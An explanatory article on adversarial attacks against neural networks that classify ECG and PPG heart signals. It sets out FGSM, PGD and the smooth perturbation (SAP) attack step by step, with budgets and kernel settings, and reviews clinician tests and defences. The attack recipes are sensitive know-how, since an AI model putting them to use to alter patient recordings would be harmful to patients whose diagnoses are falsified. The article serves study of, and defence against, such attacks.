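# Adversarial perturbations of ECG and PPG signals: how small changes mislead models that detect heart disease and predict risk

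## Background: ECG, PPG and why a tiny change can move a model's output

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a neural network's input that is computed to make the network err but should leave the correct answer unchanged. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small to see could make image classifiers mislabel images they had classified correctly. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) showed the same effect for the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that hospitals take with electrodes and some watches take from the wrist. A light sensor on the skin records a second heart signal, the photoplethysmogram (PPG). Neural networks use both signals to detect heart disease and, more recently, to estimate the risk of future illness.

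If a network outputs "normal" for a patient with atrial fibrillation (AF), a common disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart activate chaotically, the patient may not get treatment that would lower the risk of stroke. Most experiments on adversarial perturbations so far alter stored ECG recordings in software and test heart rhythm classifiers. Far fewer deal with PPG, risk scores, or attacks that pass through a real sensor.

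### What an ECG records

An ECG is a graph of voltage against time. Each lead shows the voltage between a specific combination of electrodes; a standard hospital ECG has twelve leads and a watch has one. Every normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of shapes. The typical sizes of these shapes below come from *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods*, and the last column compares them with a change of 10 microvolts (µV), or 0.01 millivolts (mV).

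| Part of the trace | What the heart does | Typical height | Typical duration | 10 µV as a share of the height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P wave | The atria (upper chambers) activate | 0.1–0.2 mV | 60–80 ms | 5–10% |
| QRS complex | The ventricles (lower chambers) activate | about 1 mV | 80–120 ms | about 1% |
| ST segment | The ventricles stay activated | near the baseline | 100–120 ms | – |
| T wave | The ventricles recover electrically | 0.1–0.3 mV | 120–160 ms | 3–10% |

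These figures vary a good deal from person to person. The QRS complex sometimes reaches 2–3 mV, according to *Initial Study Using Electrocardiogram for Authentication and Identification*.

Cardiologists read both the timing and the shapes of the waves. In AF, for example, the P waves disappear and the intervals between R peaks (the tall spikes of the QRS complexes) become irregular. According to PhysioNet (2017), a public archive of physiological recordings, noise badly degrades detectors that rely on the small atrial waves, while R peaks are much easier to find in a noisy trace.

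An ST segment that sits too high can be a sign of acute injury to the heart muscle, as in a heart attack. *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* gives the usual limit as 0.1 mV in most leads. The limit is higher in the chest leads V2 and V3, at 0.15 mV for women, 0.2 mV for men aged 40 and over, and 0.25 mV for younger men. A change of 10 µV (0.01 mV) is a tenth of the lowest limit, so it cannot make a flat ST segment abnormal. But it can raise a borderline segment from 0.095 mV to 0.105 mV, and it is then debatable whether the correct diagnosis has stayed the same.

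### What a PPG records

A PPG sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back or passes through. Each heartbeat pushes a pulse of blood into the small vessels, the blood absorbs some of the light, and the reading rises and falls with the pulse. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Photoplethysmography Data* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes sensors with the detector opposite the light source, as in a fingertip clip, and sensors with the detector beside the source to catch reflected light, as in a watch. Devices use green, red or infrared light, and several studies found green less affected by movement.

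PPG therefore records the heartbeat as a delayed, rather smooth mechanical signal, with no P wave or QRS complex. It also needs fewer samples per second than ECG. *Establishing best practices in photoplethysmography signal acquisition and processing* reports minimum acceptable rates of 10 samples per second (10 Hz) for heart rate and 25 Hz for pulse variability. Most wearables sample below 100 Hz, according to *Heart Rate Variability and Pulse Rate Variability*, while the common ECG datasets are sampled at 300 to 500 Hz.

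The sizes of perturbations are harder to compare for PPG than for ECG. An ECG measures voltage, so "10 µV" means the same on every machine. The height of a PPG wave depends on the sensor, the skin and the pressure of the strap, and researchers usually rescale it before feeding it to a model, so limits on the size of PPG perturbations have no common unit.

### From a waveform to a diagnosis or a risk score

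To a network, a recording is a list of numbers, one for each sample point. Most of the networks in this field are convolutional: short filters slide along the signal, and each filter multiplies neighbouring samples by its weights and adds up the products. Later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones, so that they respond to longer and more complicated patterns. The last layer produces one number for each possible diagnosis, the logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. With only two possible answers, a logit $z$ becomes the probability

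$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

so that a logit of 0 means 50%, a negative logit less and a positive logit more.

Han and colleagues attacked a network of this kind that had 13 layers and four outputs: normal rhythm, AF, other rhythm, and noise. On unperturbed recordings, its accuracy averaged 88% over the three rhythm classes.

A model that predicts risk works in much the same way. The network has one output, and its training labels record what later happened to the patient instead of what a cardiologist saw in the trace. Nie and colleagues cite a model that uses PPG to predict the 10-year risk of a major cardiovascular event. A clinic flags a patient only when the score exceeds a decision threshold, so the harm from a given shift depends on how close the score already was to that threshold.

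Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. With little extra computation, the same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to every sample of the input signal. Anyone with a copy of the network can therefore work out whether to raise or lower each sample to make the output worse.

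### Four ECG datasets that recur

- PhysioNet 2017: 8,528 public single-lead recordings from a device made by the company AliveCor, 9 to 61 seconds long with a median of 30, at 300 Hz, in the four classes just mentioned.
- MIT-BIH: 48 half-hour, two-channel recordings from 47 people at 360 Hz, with about 110,000 labelled heartbeats, published in full by Moody and Mark in *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (2005).
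- CPSC2018: 6,877 public twelve-lead recordings from 11 Chinese hospitals, at 500 Hz, with one normal and eight abnormal classes, from the *China Physiological Signal Challenge 2018*.
- PTB-XL: 21,799 ten-second, twelve-lead recordings from 18,869 patients, at 500 Hz and 100 Hz, in five broad diagnostic groups, described by Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (2022).

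None of these contains PPG.

A single expert first labelled the PhysioNet 2017 recordings, and the organisers later revised the labels. In the original release, 46 of the 8,528 recordings were labelled as noise; in the version that Han and colleagues used, 279 were. When an attack changes a network's output on such a recording, the correct answer may itself be in doubt. In MIT-BIH, 25 of the 48 recordings were included because they contain uncommon arrhythmias, so an error rate on the whole set does not carry over to ordinary patients.

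### What an attacker wants and what an attacker knows

Han and colleagues put two conditions on an adversarial example. The perturbation must keep the label of the original recording (label preservation), and the result must still look like a real input (physiological plausibility). A perturbed recording can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, a jagged trace may clearly show the same rhythm as before but not look like anything a heart and a sensor could produce together.

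An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "normal" for a recording of AF. Targeted attacks are harder to achieve but often matter more medically, since changing the output from AF to "noise" would probably just prompt a second recording.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, point out that this describes an insider, or a designer who tests a model against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, as the buyer of a commercial device might. Wu and colleagues describe how such an attacker can query the device many times, train a substitute model on its outputs,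 and compute the perturbation on the substitute. This can work because a perturbation made on one model tends to fool another model built for the same task, a property called transfer.

Studies usually summarize the outcome as an attack success rate, which is hard to interpret without its denominator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network classifies 88 of 100 recordings correctly and an attack makes it fail on 66 of those 88. The same experiment then gives a success rate of 75% of the correctly classified recordings, or 66% of all recordings, and an accuracy under attack of 22%.

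### How to measure the size of a perturbation

Write the recording as $x$ and the perturbation as $\delta$, a list of changes $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ with one entry for each sample point. Two measures of size dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change at any single point in the signal, while the L2 norm measures the overall size of the change across all points. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size of the attacker's change, measured by the norm the study uses.

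The choice of norm matters for an ECG. A 30-second recording at 300 Hz has 9,000 sample points. Changing every point by 10 µV up or down gives a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 10 µV and an L2 norm of about 949 µV. A single 949 µV spike has the same L2 norm, but it is as tall as a QRS complex and any reader would notice it. An L-infinity budget of 10 µV rules out the spike. Neither norm measures shape, though. A 10 µV zigzag and a slow 10 µV wave can have equal norms, but only the wave resembles something a body might produce. Han and colleagues found that a standard attack under an L-infinity budget left square-edged artefacts in the trace, so they turned to smooth perturbations.

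In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy began with changes so small that the sensor or file format would discard them, such as anything finer than one brightness step in a digital photograph. Both PTB-XL and MIT-BIH, however, would preserve a 10 µV change in an ECG. PTB-XL stores voltages in steps of 1 µV, so the change spans ten steps. MIT-BIH uses 11 bits to cover a range of 10 mV, which gives steps of about 5 µV, so the change spans two. Any argument that the change should not matter therefore has to rest on clinical judgement.

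### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a simple piece of algebra. Suppose that a logit responds to each sample in proportion to some gradient $g_i$. A perturbation then moves the logit by $g_1\delta_1 + \dots + g_n\delta_n$. An attacker who may change each sample by at most $\varepsilon$ does best to push every one of them by the full $\varepsilon$, upwards where $g_i$ is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the total is

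$$\Delta z = \varepsilon \, m \, n,$$

where $m$ is the average absolute size of the gradient. The largest change at any one point stays at $\varepsilon$, however long the recording, while the effect grows with the number of points.

Here is an illustrative calculation, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and not measured on any network. The recording has 9,000 sample points (30 seconds at 300 Hz), the mean absolute gradient is 0.00005 logits per microvolt, and the budget is 10 µV. The aligned perturbation moves the logit by

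$$10 \times 0.00005 \times 9{,}000 = 4.5.$$

If the logit for AF was −2.2, a probability of 10%, it is now +2.3, or 91%. Each microvolt of allowed perturbation adds 0.45 to the logit, so slightly under 5 µV would have been enough to raise the probability to 50%.

If each sample instead changes by the same 10 µV but with a random sign, most of the contributions cancel. Their sum is zero on average and typically about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$ in size, or 0.05 logits here (a little more if the gradients are very uneven). The probability stays between roughly 9.5% and 10.5%. To match the effect of the aligned perturbation at half its maximum size, random noise would have to produce a sum more than 40 standard deviations from zero. This is why a network can tolerate ordinary sensor noise and still fail on a computed perturbation of the same amplitude.

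Aligned changes move the output about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as random ones, a factor of 95 in this example. The factor would be about 245 for all twelve leads of a PTB-XL recording at 500 Hz, which together hold 60,000 numbers, and about 27 for 30 seconds of PPG at 25 Hz. PPG models are not necessarily safer, because a network with fewer samples may well respond more strongly to each one. We can't tell from this calculation alone how the two effects balance.

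An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues supports this distinction. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of images with an aligned perturbation. When they trained the same kind of network on images with random noise of the same size, it still misclassified 86.2% of images with an aligned perturbation.

The algebra treats the network as linear, but deep networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs are nearly linear because this makes them easy to train. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) covers two other explanations for adversarial examples. One is that they lie in pockets of the input space that ordinary data almost never reach. The other is that networks learn features that do predict the label but that a small change can reverse.

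The feature-based account seems to fit ECGs rather well. Han and colleagues observe that people rely on coarse features, such as the R-R interval and the shape of the P wave, which small perturbations hardly change. A 10 µV change barely affects the timing of a 1 mV spike, so a network that switches from normal rhythm to AF under such a change is probably relying on something other than beat timing. This is compatible with the linear account, which explains how a large number of weak influences add up but not why the network uses them.

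### Two standard attacks: FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the aligned perturbation directly:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\nabla_x L$ for its gradient with respect to the input. The attacker runs the recording through the network, computes the gradient at each sample point, keeps only its sign, and moves each point by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes a version for an L2 budget, which divides the gradient by its L2 norm, so the change is largest where the network is most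 sensitive.

FGSM measures the gradient once, at the original recording. As the signal moves away from that point the gradient changes, and the first direction may stop being a good one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

1. Start at the original recording, or at a random point within the budget.
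2. Compute the gradient at the current signal and move every sample by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Wherever the total change now exceeds $\varepsilon$, cut it back to $\varepsilon$. This is the projection $\Pi$ onto the set $S$ of allowed perturbations.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

Han and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on ECGs with a budget of 10, a step of 1 and 20 iterations. That is enough iterations for the perturbation to reach the limit and then move back at points where the gradient has changed sign.

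PGD became the default test largely because of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, but conceded that PGD might miss isolated perturbations with much higher loss. Their evidence comes from two sets of small images, so treating PGD as the worst case for an ECG network is an extrapolation. A failed PGD attack also doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists. Certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size changes the output, requires such a proof.

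### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

The obvious defence is to train the network on attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues did this by averaging the loss on each clean image with the loss on its FGSM version, recomputing the attack as the weights changed. This training, together with a somewhat larger network, reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. On the examples the network still misclassified, its average confidence was 81.4%.

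Mądry and colleagues put the general idea into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that most increases the model's loss on a recording, given the current weights. The outer part is the training, which chooses weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of recordings, PGD computes perturbations, and an ordinary training step on the perturbed batch then updates the weights. Because every training step includes several attack steps, the method takes a lot of computation. Mądry and colleagues found that it also needs considerably larger networks than ordinary training. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits kept an accuracy of more than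 89%, compared with 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

If the inner maximum were exact, a small loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation does much harm to the training examples. PGD only approximates the maximum from below, so it may have missed a more harmful perturbation. Even an exact maximum would cover only perturbations in $S$. Training an ECG network against changes of up to 10 µV at each sample does not guarantee robustness to a slow baseline drift of 100 µV, which a loose electrode can cause without any attacker.

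## Smooth perturbations that misled a rhythm classifier

Han and colleagues wanted an attack that produced ECGs a clinician would still accept as ordinary. Their 2019 preprint contains the algorithm and the detailed results. *Nature Medicine* published the work as a research letter in March 2020 under a new title, "Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack". The attack runs in software on stored recordings and needs full access to the network's weights.

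### Why ordinary PGD leaves square waves

PGD uses the sign of the gradient at each sample, not its size. With a step of 1 and a budget of 10, a sample whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after ten steps and stays there, even if the network is barely sensitive to it. Much of the finished perturbation is therefore a square wave, which stays at +10 or −10 and jumps between them where neighbouring gradients have opposite signs. These jumps can be 20 units high and take one sampling interval, which is 3.3 ms at 300 Hz.

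Han and colleagues give no unit for their budget of 10, but it is almost certainly microvolts. In their figures, the perturbation is tiny beside the ECG trace on the same voltage scale. A budget of 10 mV would be about ten times the height of a QRS complex, and 10 would also be enormous for a signal rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, a common way to prepare data for a network. Jia and Liao (2025) treat 10 µV as a standard limit for imperceptible changes to an ECG, which is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it.

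A 20 µV jump is only 0.2 mm high at the usual printing scale of 10 mm per millivolt. It would disappear inside a QRS complex, where a spike that rises by 1 mV in 40 ms already changes by about 80 µV from one sample to the next. A reader probably notices the square edges in the flat stretches between beats, where there are no steep changes to mask them. Han and colleagues thought a physician would probably recognize that such a trace was not a real ECG.

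### Smoothing inside the attack

The obvious repair is to run PGD and then smooth the result. This wastes much of the attack, because PGD chose each value on the assumption that it would reach the network unaltered. Han and colleagues instead built the smoothing into the optimization and called the result smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP). The attacker adjusts a list of numbers $\theta$, one for each sample, and the network sees only a smoothed version of it:

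$$x' = x + w \circledast \theta, \qquad w = \tfrac{1}{5}\,(K_1 + K_2 + K_3 + K_4 + K_5).$$

The symbol $\circledast$ means convolution, which here replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights $w$ are the average of five Gaussian kernels, $K_1$ to $K_5$. Each kernel is a set of weights that add up to 1 and are proportional to $\exp(-k^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $k$ is the distance from the centre. The kernels are 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples long, with $\sigma$ of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. The narrowest puts 40% of its weight on the central sample, and the widest is close to a plain average. At 300 Hz they span about 17 to 63 ms, so the widest is about as long as a short P wave.

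The attack runs as follows.

1. Run ordinary PGD on the recording for 20 iterations and take the perturbation it finds as the first $\theta$.
2. Smooth $\theta$ with each of the five kernels, average the five results and add the average to the recording.
3. Run the network on the sum and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$, through the smoothing.
4. Move every entry of $\theta$ by 1 in the direction that raises the loss, and cut back any entry that has gone beyond −10 or +10.
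5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 40 iterations.

SAP clips $\theta$ around zero because $\theta$ is the perturbation itself, whereas ordinary PGD clips the perturbed signal around the recording $x$. The weights of each kernel add up to 1, so smoothing keeps the values of $\theta$ between −10 and +10, and the signal that the network receives stays within the budget.

The kernels also limit how abruptly the perturbation can change. Their average gives the central sample a weight of about 0.17, so two neighbouring samples of a SAP perturbation can differ by at most about 3.3 µV, compared with 20 µV for PGD. If $\theta$ alternates between +10 and −10 at every sample, the kernels shrink this zigzag to about 0.4 µV.

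The linear algebra behind FGSM shows what the attacker gains and loses. Write $g$ for the gradient of the output with respect to the signal. Because the averaged kernel $w$ is symmetric, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is simply $w \circledast g$, the smoothed gradient (apart from small effects at the ends of the recording). If the network were exactly linear, the three methods would move the output by these amounts:

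| Method | Movement of the output |
|---|---|
| PGD, no smoothing | $\varepsilon \sum_i \lvert g_i \rvert$ |
| PGD, smoothed afterwards | $\varepsilon \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,(w \circledast g)_i$ |
| SAP | $\varepsilon \sum_i \lvert (w \circledast g)_i \rvert$ |

SAP always does at least as well as smoothing afterwards. Where the gradient at one sample has the opposite sign to the average around it, smoothing afterwards pushes the wrong way and makes that term in the sum negative, while SAP follows the sign of the average. SAP can't beat unsmoothed PGD in this linear picture, because positive and negative gradients cancel inside the average. This weakens the attack only a little if the network responds to slow patterns, but a lot if it responds to differences between adjacent samples. Han and colleagues report no success rate for plain PGD at the same budget, so we can't tell from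 their experiment how much smoothing weakened their attack.

*Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (2022) describes the smoothing as the only difference between SAP and PGD. Later researchers have tested defences against both, as in *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022).

A smooth perturbation can still be physiologically implausible. The algorithm does not tie the perturbation to the heartbeat, so it can add a small bump before one beat and a small dip before the next. SAP removes the square edges, which are one visible sign of tampering, but whoever looks at the trace must still judge whether it is plausible.

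### Three in four correct diagnoses changed

Han and colleagues trained the 13-layer network on 90% of the 8,528 single-lead recordings in PhysioNet 2017 and kept the other 10%, about 853 recordings, for testing. The whole set contained 5,076 recordings labelled normal, 758 labelled AF, 2,415 labelled as another rhythm and 279 labelled as noise. Besides its average accuracy of 88% on the three rhythm classes, the network had an F1 score of 0.87. (F1 combines the share of a class that the network finds with the share of its alarms for that class that are right.)

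The attack tried to get AF recordings classified as normal, and normal, "other" and noise recordings classified as any wrong class. It changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had originally classified correctly. If the network's accuracy over all four classes was also near 88% before the attack, it still classified roughly 23% of the whole test set correctly afterward.

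The 74% includes every change of diagnosis. Han and colleagues give no separate rate for turning AF into normal, the error they considered most dangerous, and little can be inferred about it from the overall figure because AF recordings make up only 9% of the data. If they made up the same share of the correctly classified test recordings, the success rate on AF could be anywhere from zero, with 81% on everything else, to 100%, with 71% on everything else. The rate is above zero, because in one published example the network labelled a trace as AF with 100% confidence and the perturbed version as normal, also with 100% confidence.

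Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), which covers the journal version, repeats the 74% figure but wrongly describes it as the share of normal recordings that the network mistook for AF. It also reproduces the journal's example of a normal trace turned into AF. The caption gives the network's original confidence as 100%, while the preprint gives 99%, but the difference doesn't affect any conclusion.

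These results are for one network, trained on recordings from one make of device. A longer search, a different starting point or a slightly larger budget might also have misled the network on some of the remaining 26% of recordings.

### The diagnosis stayed the same

An attack of this kind means little if the perturbation changes what the trace shows. Han and colleagues therefore recruited two clinicians, a board-certified specialist in medicine and a specialist in cardiac electrophysiology, the study of heart rhythm. The two looked at 250 pairs, each an original recording and its perturbed version, and judged whether both belonged to the same class. On average, they judged that 246.5 pairs (98.6%) did.

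Han and colleagues also write that the network misdiagnosed 98.6% of the perturbed signals. The pairs that the clinicians judged apparently came from attacks that had already succeeded. If so, the figure is just the share of pairs in which the clinicians saw no change of class, not a second, much higher success rate.

The result is good evidence that the perturbations preserved the labels, but people shown two nearly identical traces side by side have a reason to answer "same" even when they are unsure what either one shows. A harder test would have clinicians diagnose each trace separately, without knowing which traces belong together. *ECGadv* (2019), which describes another early attack that limits perturbations by a smoothness metric, includes a small test of this kind. Cardiologists labelled 48 shuffled traces and gave every perturbed one the same label as its original. This agreement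 and the small size of the change, at most about a tenth of a P wave's height, make it likely that the correct diagnosis stayed the same in nearly all of the recordings.

### The perturbation was hard to see, but not invisible

Han and colleagues describe their examples as indistinguishable from the originals to cardiologists. Lior Jankelson, the senior author and an electrophysiologist at NYU Langone Health, went further in an interview with Healio, *Safety, reliability crucial in AI development for ECG readings* (2020), claiming that a human reviewer "would not see any difference", but the team's second test does not support this.

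In that test, the same clinicians saw pairs of traces and tried to tell the real ECG from the perturbed one. They were right 95% of the time on average for 100 pairs made by ordinary PGD, and 62% of the time for 100 pairs made by SAP. Smoothing therefore made the attack much harder to spot, though 62% is still above the 50% expected from guessing.

Chance could in principle explain the gap. A person who guesses on $n$ pairs gets $n/2$ right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. For 100 pairs, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 5. The last column below gives the probability that guessing would produce a score at least as far from half as the observed one, in either direction.

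| Reader | Correct on SAP pairs | Standard deviations above guessing | Probability under guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrophysiology specialist | 65 of 100 | 3.0 | about 0.004 |
| Medicine specialist | 59 of 100 | 1.8 | about 0.09 |
| Both together | 124 of 200 | 3.4 | about 0.0008 |

The electrophysiologist almost certainly saw a difference between the traces, though the other clinician may have been guessing. The combined figure treats the 200 judgements as independent, which slightly overstates the evidence if both looked at the same 100 pairs, but the electrophysiologist's result is enough by itself to reject "indistinguishable". It also counts against Jankelson's statement to Healio that even an expert electrophysiologist would find the two traces completely similar.

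These scores give a rough estimate of how often the readers really saw the difference. Suppose that a reader sees it in a share $d$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest. The share of correct answers is then $d + (1-d)/2$, so $d$ is twice the score minus 1. A score of 62% means that the readers saw the difference in about 24% of pairs, and a score of 95% means about 90%. The electrophysiologist's 65% gives 30%. With only two readers, these are loose estimates (the 95% interval for the combined score is about 55% to 69%, which corresponds to a $d$ of 10% to 38%).

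The test also favoured the clinicians, who knew that one trace in each pair was fake and saw it next to the original. A doctor who receives a single ECG from a patient's watch has no original to compare it with and no reason to suspect an attack, and would probably notice much less. The 62% is therefore evidence against calling the traces "indistinguishable", but it gives little reason to expect clinics to catch such an attack by eye.

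The two tests also measure different things, the first whether the diagnosis is still the same and the second whether the tampering leaves a visible trace. A clinician can notice slight ripples on a flat stretch of the recording and still read normal rhythm with complete confidence. The two results can differ widely, as with PGD, where readers could spot nearly all the examples even though the budget was just as small. When only a machine reads a patient's ECG, the danger to the patient depends on label preservation. Visibility matters when somebody is checking for fraud, as in a clinical trial or an insurance claim, two of the settings that Han and colleagues worried about.

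### What "not rare" means here

Han and colleagues ran three experiments, starting from a successful SAP example, to try to rule out the possibility that a perturbation fools the network only if every sample has exactly the right value. Such a perturbation would be only a curiosity, because the slightest disturbance would undo it.

In the first, they added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each sample, smoothed the whole perturbation again with the same five kernels and clipped it to the budget. They did this 1,000 times for one recording, and the network misclassified every result. Adding noise could still produce adversarial examples for 87.6% of the test recordings that they had successfully attacked, but they do not state how many noisy copies they made of each recording.

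Smoothing averages out most of the noise. With these kernels, its standard deviation falls from 5 µV to about 1.5 µV, less than a sixth of the budget. Random changes also move a network's output far less than aligned ones do, so the linear account implies that most attacks should survive. The 12.4% that failed were probably close to the boundary between two diagnoses. Some may have failed because the second round of smoothing weakens the computed perturbation as well as the noise.

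Many of the 1,000 noisy variants cross one another at some point in time. In the second experiment, Han and colleagues joined the part of one variant before a crossing to the part of the other after it, which avoids a visible jump. The network misclassified every resulting hybrid. This result adds only a little to the first, because all the variants contain nearly the same underlying perturbation, and so do their hybrids.

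For the third, they recorded the highest and lowest values that the 1,000 variants reached at each time point, which gave a band along the ECG. They then drew a random value within the band at each time point, smoothed the result, and repeated this 1,000 times. The network again misclassified all 1,000 signals, which they took to show that all smooth signals in the band are adversarial.

That conclusion is too strong. Independent random draws largely cancel when the kernels average them, so the smoothed signals stay near the middle of the band. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 µV, the band is about 10 µV wide, but the new signals typically stray only about 1 µV from its midline. The experiment therefore hardly ever tests a smooth signal that runs along the band's edge. Han and colleagues also say the band surrounds the original ECG. If the original stays inside it throughout,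 the band contains at least one smooth signal that the network classifies correctly.

The three experiments establish that a typical SAP example has many adversarial neighbours. An attacker therefore has some room for error and can make many variants of one successful attack, which would undermine a defence that looks for exact copies of known perturbations. The tests did not include perturbations that were shifted in time, stretched or filtered by a device, all of which could happen in real hardware.

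These experiments did not test whether such signals are also "not rare" in ordinary recordings. Every experiment began with a perturbation that an optimizer had found, and none measured how often random noise of the same size, added to a clean ECG, changes the diagnosis. The 74% is likewise a rate under deliberate attack, not the share of watch recordings that a network gets wrong in daily use.

### Who would be at risk, and the remedies proposed

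Han and colleagues list pacemakers and defibrillators among the possible targets, since these devices also interpret the heart's electrical signal, but they did not attack any device. According to Medical Xpress, the researchers acknowledged that a hacker would have difficulty repeating the attack on real equipment. The more immediate risk is probably that someone alters a file after the recording. One of their remedies is for platforms that handle medical data to certify that nobody has changed a recording between the sensor and the analysis.

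Their other proposals concern the network. They expected adversarial training to protect only against known attack methods, and preferred mathematical proofs of robustness. They also suggested steering networks towards coarser features such as the R-R interval, or supplying established ECG markers alongside the raw signal. Jankelson similarly suggested to Healio combining neural networks with traditional classifiers based on physiology. The preprint contains no experiments on these proposals.

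For now, Jankelson advised that an expert should personally review every ECG used for a medical decision. The 98.6% agreement in the first clinician test supports this advice, because a doctor who reads the perturbed trace will nearly always reach the same diagnosis as from the original, whether or not the tampering is visible. But Han and colleagues call it impractical for clinicians to analyse the huge number of recordings that consumer devices produce. A false "normal" from a watch is also the result least likely to reach a cardiologist, because the wearer has no reason to seek a second opinion.

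## One perturbation reused across many recordings

Han and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for every recording. An attacker can do this when tampering with stored files, but not when disturbing a monitor while it is measuring, because the recording does not exist yet. Huangxun Chen and colleagues studied both situations in *ECGadv*, published at the AI conference AAAI in April 2020.

An attacker who intercepts an ECG on its way from a home device to a cloud service can compute a perturbation for that exact recording. The change has to look harmless because patients and cardiologists may open the file later. An attacker who targets a wearable that analyses the signal on the device can't predict where in the heartbeat the perturbation will land and, because ECGs are private, may never have seen one from the victim. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a perturbation that works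 at any point in the heartbeat and on other people's ECGs. Both of their attacks need the network's weights.

### People compare curves by their shape

Attacks on images usually keep the perturbation's L2 or L-infinity norm small, on the assumption that a small norm means an invisible change. Chen and colleagues doubted that this holds for ECGs. They illustrated the problem with two lists of values between −1 and 1 that differ by 0.1 at a few points. The lists look much alike when shown as strips of grey, but the differences stand out when they are plotted as curves.

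They also relied on research into how people match curves. In *Evaluating Subjective Accuracy in Time Series Pattern-Matching Using Human-Annotated Rankings*, Eichmann and Zgraggen had online workers rank curves by their similarity to eight hand-drawn patterns. The curves showed crime rates, share prices, basketball scores and temperatures. The workers' rankings came closest to those of dynamic time warping, a method that stretches or squeezes parts of one curve in time to fit the other. Euclidean distance, the L2 norm of the difference between two curves, did equally well at best.

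In *Comparing Similarity Perception in Time Series Visualizations*, Gogolou, Tsandilas and colleagues showed 18 volunteers the same recordings of brain activity as line charts and as strips of colour. The volunteers chose the best match by time warping 1.87 times as often as the best match by Euclidean distance when they saw line charts, but only 1.23 times as often when they saw strips of colour.

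In both studies, people judged which of several clearly different curves looked most alike. Neither tested whether people notice a faint ripple on an ECG, so the two studies are better evidence for the general idea that shape matters than for any particular way of measuring it.

Time warping itself was too slow for an attack. A differentiable version took about 12 seconds of processor time per iteration, and one adversarial example needs hundreds of iterations. At 300 iterations, each example would take about an hour.

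### The smoothness metric

Chen and colleagues replaced time warping with a much cheaper measure. It takes the difference between each value of the perturbation and the value before it, and computes the variance of these differences:

$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \operatorname{var}(\delta_2-\delta_1,\; \delta_3-\delta_2,\; \dots,\; \delta_n-\delta_{n-1}).$$

A low score means the perturbation is smooth. The following invented perturbations, each five samples long, show how the score differs from the L2 norm. The last two columns are in squared microvolts.

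| Perturbation (µV) | Successive differences | Smoothness score | Squared L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag: 10, −10, 10, −10, 10 | −20, 20, −20, 20 | 400 | 500 |
| Bump: 0, 5, 10, 5, 0 | 5, 5, −5, −5 | 25 | 150 |
| Offset: 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Ramp: 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 750 |

The zigzag and the offset have the same L2 norm, but the offset only moves the whole trace up by a tenth of a millimetre on standard paper. This is harmless, as the smoothness metric correctly indicates.

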